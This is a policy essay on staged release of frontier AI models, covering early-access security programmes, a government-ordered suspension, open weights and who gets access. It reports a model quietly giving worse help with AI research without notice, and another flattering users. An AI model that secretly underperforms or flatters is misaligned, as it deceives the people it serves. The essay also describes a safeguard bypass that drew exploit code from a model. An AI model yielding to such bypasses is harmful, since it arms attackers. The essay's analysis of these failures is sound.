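A restricted stage produces far more use than most tests. Suppose 50 organisations each have 100 people who give a model 20 tasks a day. That is 100,000 tasks a day, or 1.3 million in 13 days. If no failures occur in that time, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 430,000, by the same calculation as for test runs. With 100 million uses a day after general release, a rate at that limit would still mean about 230 failures a day. To rule out rates above 1 in 10 million, the same organisations would have to use the model for 300 days without a failure.

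More time with the same partners helps only if later users resemble them. Vetted security teams are a poor sample of the public. They have agreed to rules, their employers can see what they do, and they have a professional reason to avoid causing damage. They are unlikely to try hundreds of jailbreaks, ask for help with a poison, or treat the model as a friend during a personal crisis. A year of use by these teams won't reveal a failure that occurs only with people who do such things.

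The early users may not have the same product that the public will get. Mythos 5's users work with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Fairwind partners have a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. Their work can show how capable the model is and whether it oversteps its instructions. But it provides almost no evidence about whether the missing safeguards would withstand an attack, so a developer needs other testers to find that out. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which people spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

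A wide release also exposes problems that the developer didn't regard as failures. After Fable 5's launch, users learned that it gave worse help with some AI research without any notice. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic changed the model to openly refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model. Two months of Glasswing hadn't prompted this change, perhaps because people securing software seldom ask a model to help train another one.

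*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early users. This would bring in a wider range of uses, and testers could publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access. A developer could get part of the benefit more easily by adding a small random sample of ordinary customers to its early users, with all the public safeguards in place.

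### Whether the head start helped defenders

The best evidence that at least some defenders benefited comes from Anthropic. By 2 June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 200 each. Anthropic had also used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers fixed both flaws.

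The 10,000 figure is harder to interpret because it is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, and users are safer only after someone fixes a flaw and they install the fix. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. If maintainers could fix 100 of these flaws a day, they would have fixed 5,600 in the eight weeks to 2 June and needed another 44 days for the rest, even if nobody found any more. Maintainers in that position would benefit more from help with repairs than from another scanner.

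Google's evidence is thinner. Google reported that Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by other frontier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. Flynn claims that Google's tools can produce tested patches in minutes, when people needed weeks. This would ease the bottleneck, but a hospital still has to find a safe time to install the patch.

Releasing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. An organisation that installs updates once a month could therefore be exposed for weeks if attackers had such a model. The head start has to be long enough for partners to find the flaws and for ordinary users to install the fixes.

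Anthropic's first partners had 63 days with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 went on general release, but those who joined on 2 June had at most a week. Fable's cyber safeguards probably prolonged both groups' advantage over attackers, which lasts until attackers get comparable help. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

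The head start probably did some good, but how much is unknown. A stronger study would compare successful attacks on software that partners had scanned with successful attacks on similar software that they hadn't. Without such a comparison, it is possible that attackers would not have found most of the flaws anyway.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI's best-known reversal was of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version, released on 25 April 2025, was so agreeable that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It later admitted that it had no test for this behaviour before release. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

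That trial was a release stage with ordinary users, but it still missed the problem because people like flattery. A representative sample doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI could reverse the release fairly easily because it still had the older version and controlled the servers.

The suspension of Fable 5 was different because a government ordered it. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

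Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

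If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the order was disproportionate. But the explanation comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in calling the problem minor. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so officials may have had other reasons. The claim about weaker models is the most useful part of Anthropic's defence, because anyone with the Amazon report can test it.

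Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also covers the return.

The shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but that doing so may cut off many people it wasn't aimed at. The order concerned foreigners, yet American customers also lost access, as did the defenders for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5. The shutdown would have done much less damage if Anthropic had been able to block only one country, group or type of request. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could fall back on those.

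Governments and developers also had no shared way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. If governments and developers had already agreed on a scale, that score would have been an argument against suspending the model.

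Withdrawal also can't undo what has already happened. An attacker keeps any exploit the model has written, and a competitor keeps any answers it has collected for training. Anthropic now retains traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The records also help it find out what people did before a withdrawal, but business customers lose some privacy.

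### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, such as those of gpt-oss, can train its safeguards away. The developer can remove the original download or forbid certain uses in the licence, but neither stops someone who already has a copy and ignores the licence.

A mistaken release costs far more when the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw them. As an invented example, suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage a day. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after 20 days, the expected damage is $400,000. If the weights are public and the damage continues for two years until other defences catch up, the expected damage is $14.6 million. A developer can therefore be justified in hosting a model despite a doubt that is good reason to withhold its weights.

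Staging still has some use when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, but every step has to come before it publishes the full model. The developer can host the model first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if the results are good. It can also give defenders a few months with the hosted model. It can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or retrain the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

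Stable Diffusion's leak is a warning for restricted models too. If somebody steals the weights of a model that only 200 organisations can use, the restricted stage ends because the developer can no longer control who uses the model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, as in Glasswing, a careless partner can leak access to the model but not the weights.

### Who gets the head start

Staged access favours organisations that are already powerful. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies, several of which compete with smaller firms that had to wait. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so partners could get to know its programming skills before their rivals had anything similar. Applicants to Fairwind must go through their Google Cloud account team, which makes it easier for existing customers to join and gives others a reason to become customers.

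Access is also unequal between countries. The second group of Glasswing partners came from more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. When the US government began to restore access to Mythos 5 in June, American organisations regained it before foreign partners did. A foreign hospital or electricity company that relies on such a model therefore depends on US government decisions for its access, even if it has done nothing wrong.

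The best defence of starting with large organisations is that a flaw fixed in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update. A small medical clinic in a country with no Glasswing partners still benefits when the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw. On this reasoning, a developer should start with the organisations whose software the most people depend on, and these tend to be large. Admitting many more at once would also increase the chance that one of them misuses its access or lets an intruder in. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and Google says the cybersecurity clinics it funds have supported more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities.

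This reply is convincing for shared software, but much less so for programs that a small organisation wrote for itself, which no partner will scan. Small organisations also tend to be slow to install updates, so a wave of published fixes could leave them worse off for a while. Nor does the reply justify letting the companies that sell the models choose who benefits. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, which would be an improvement, particularly if it included governments outside the United States.

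Whoever chooses which organisations get access will need a faster method. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, but it gave access to only about 200 in the first eight weeks. At that rate, reaching 100,000 would take more than 70 years. Open applications and levels of access, as in its October programme, should speed this up. Most small organisations will probably still have to rely on the public models, so they would benefit most from classifiers that can distinguish defenders' requests from attackers'.
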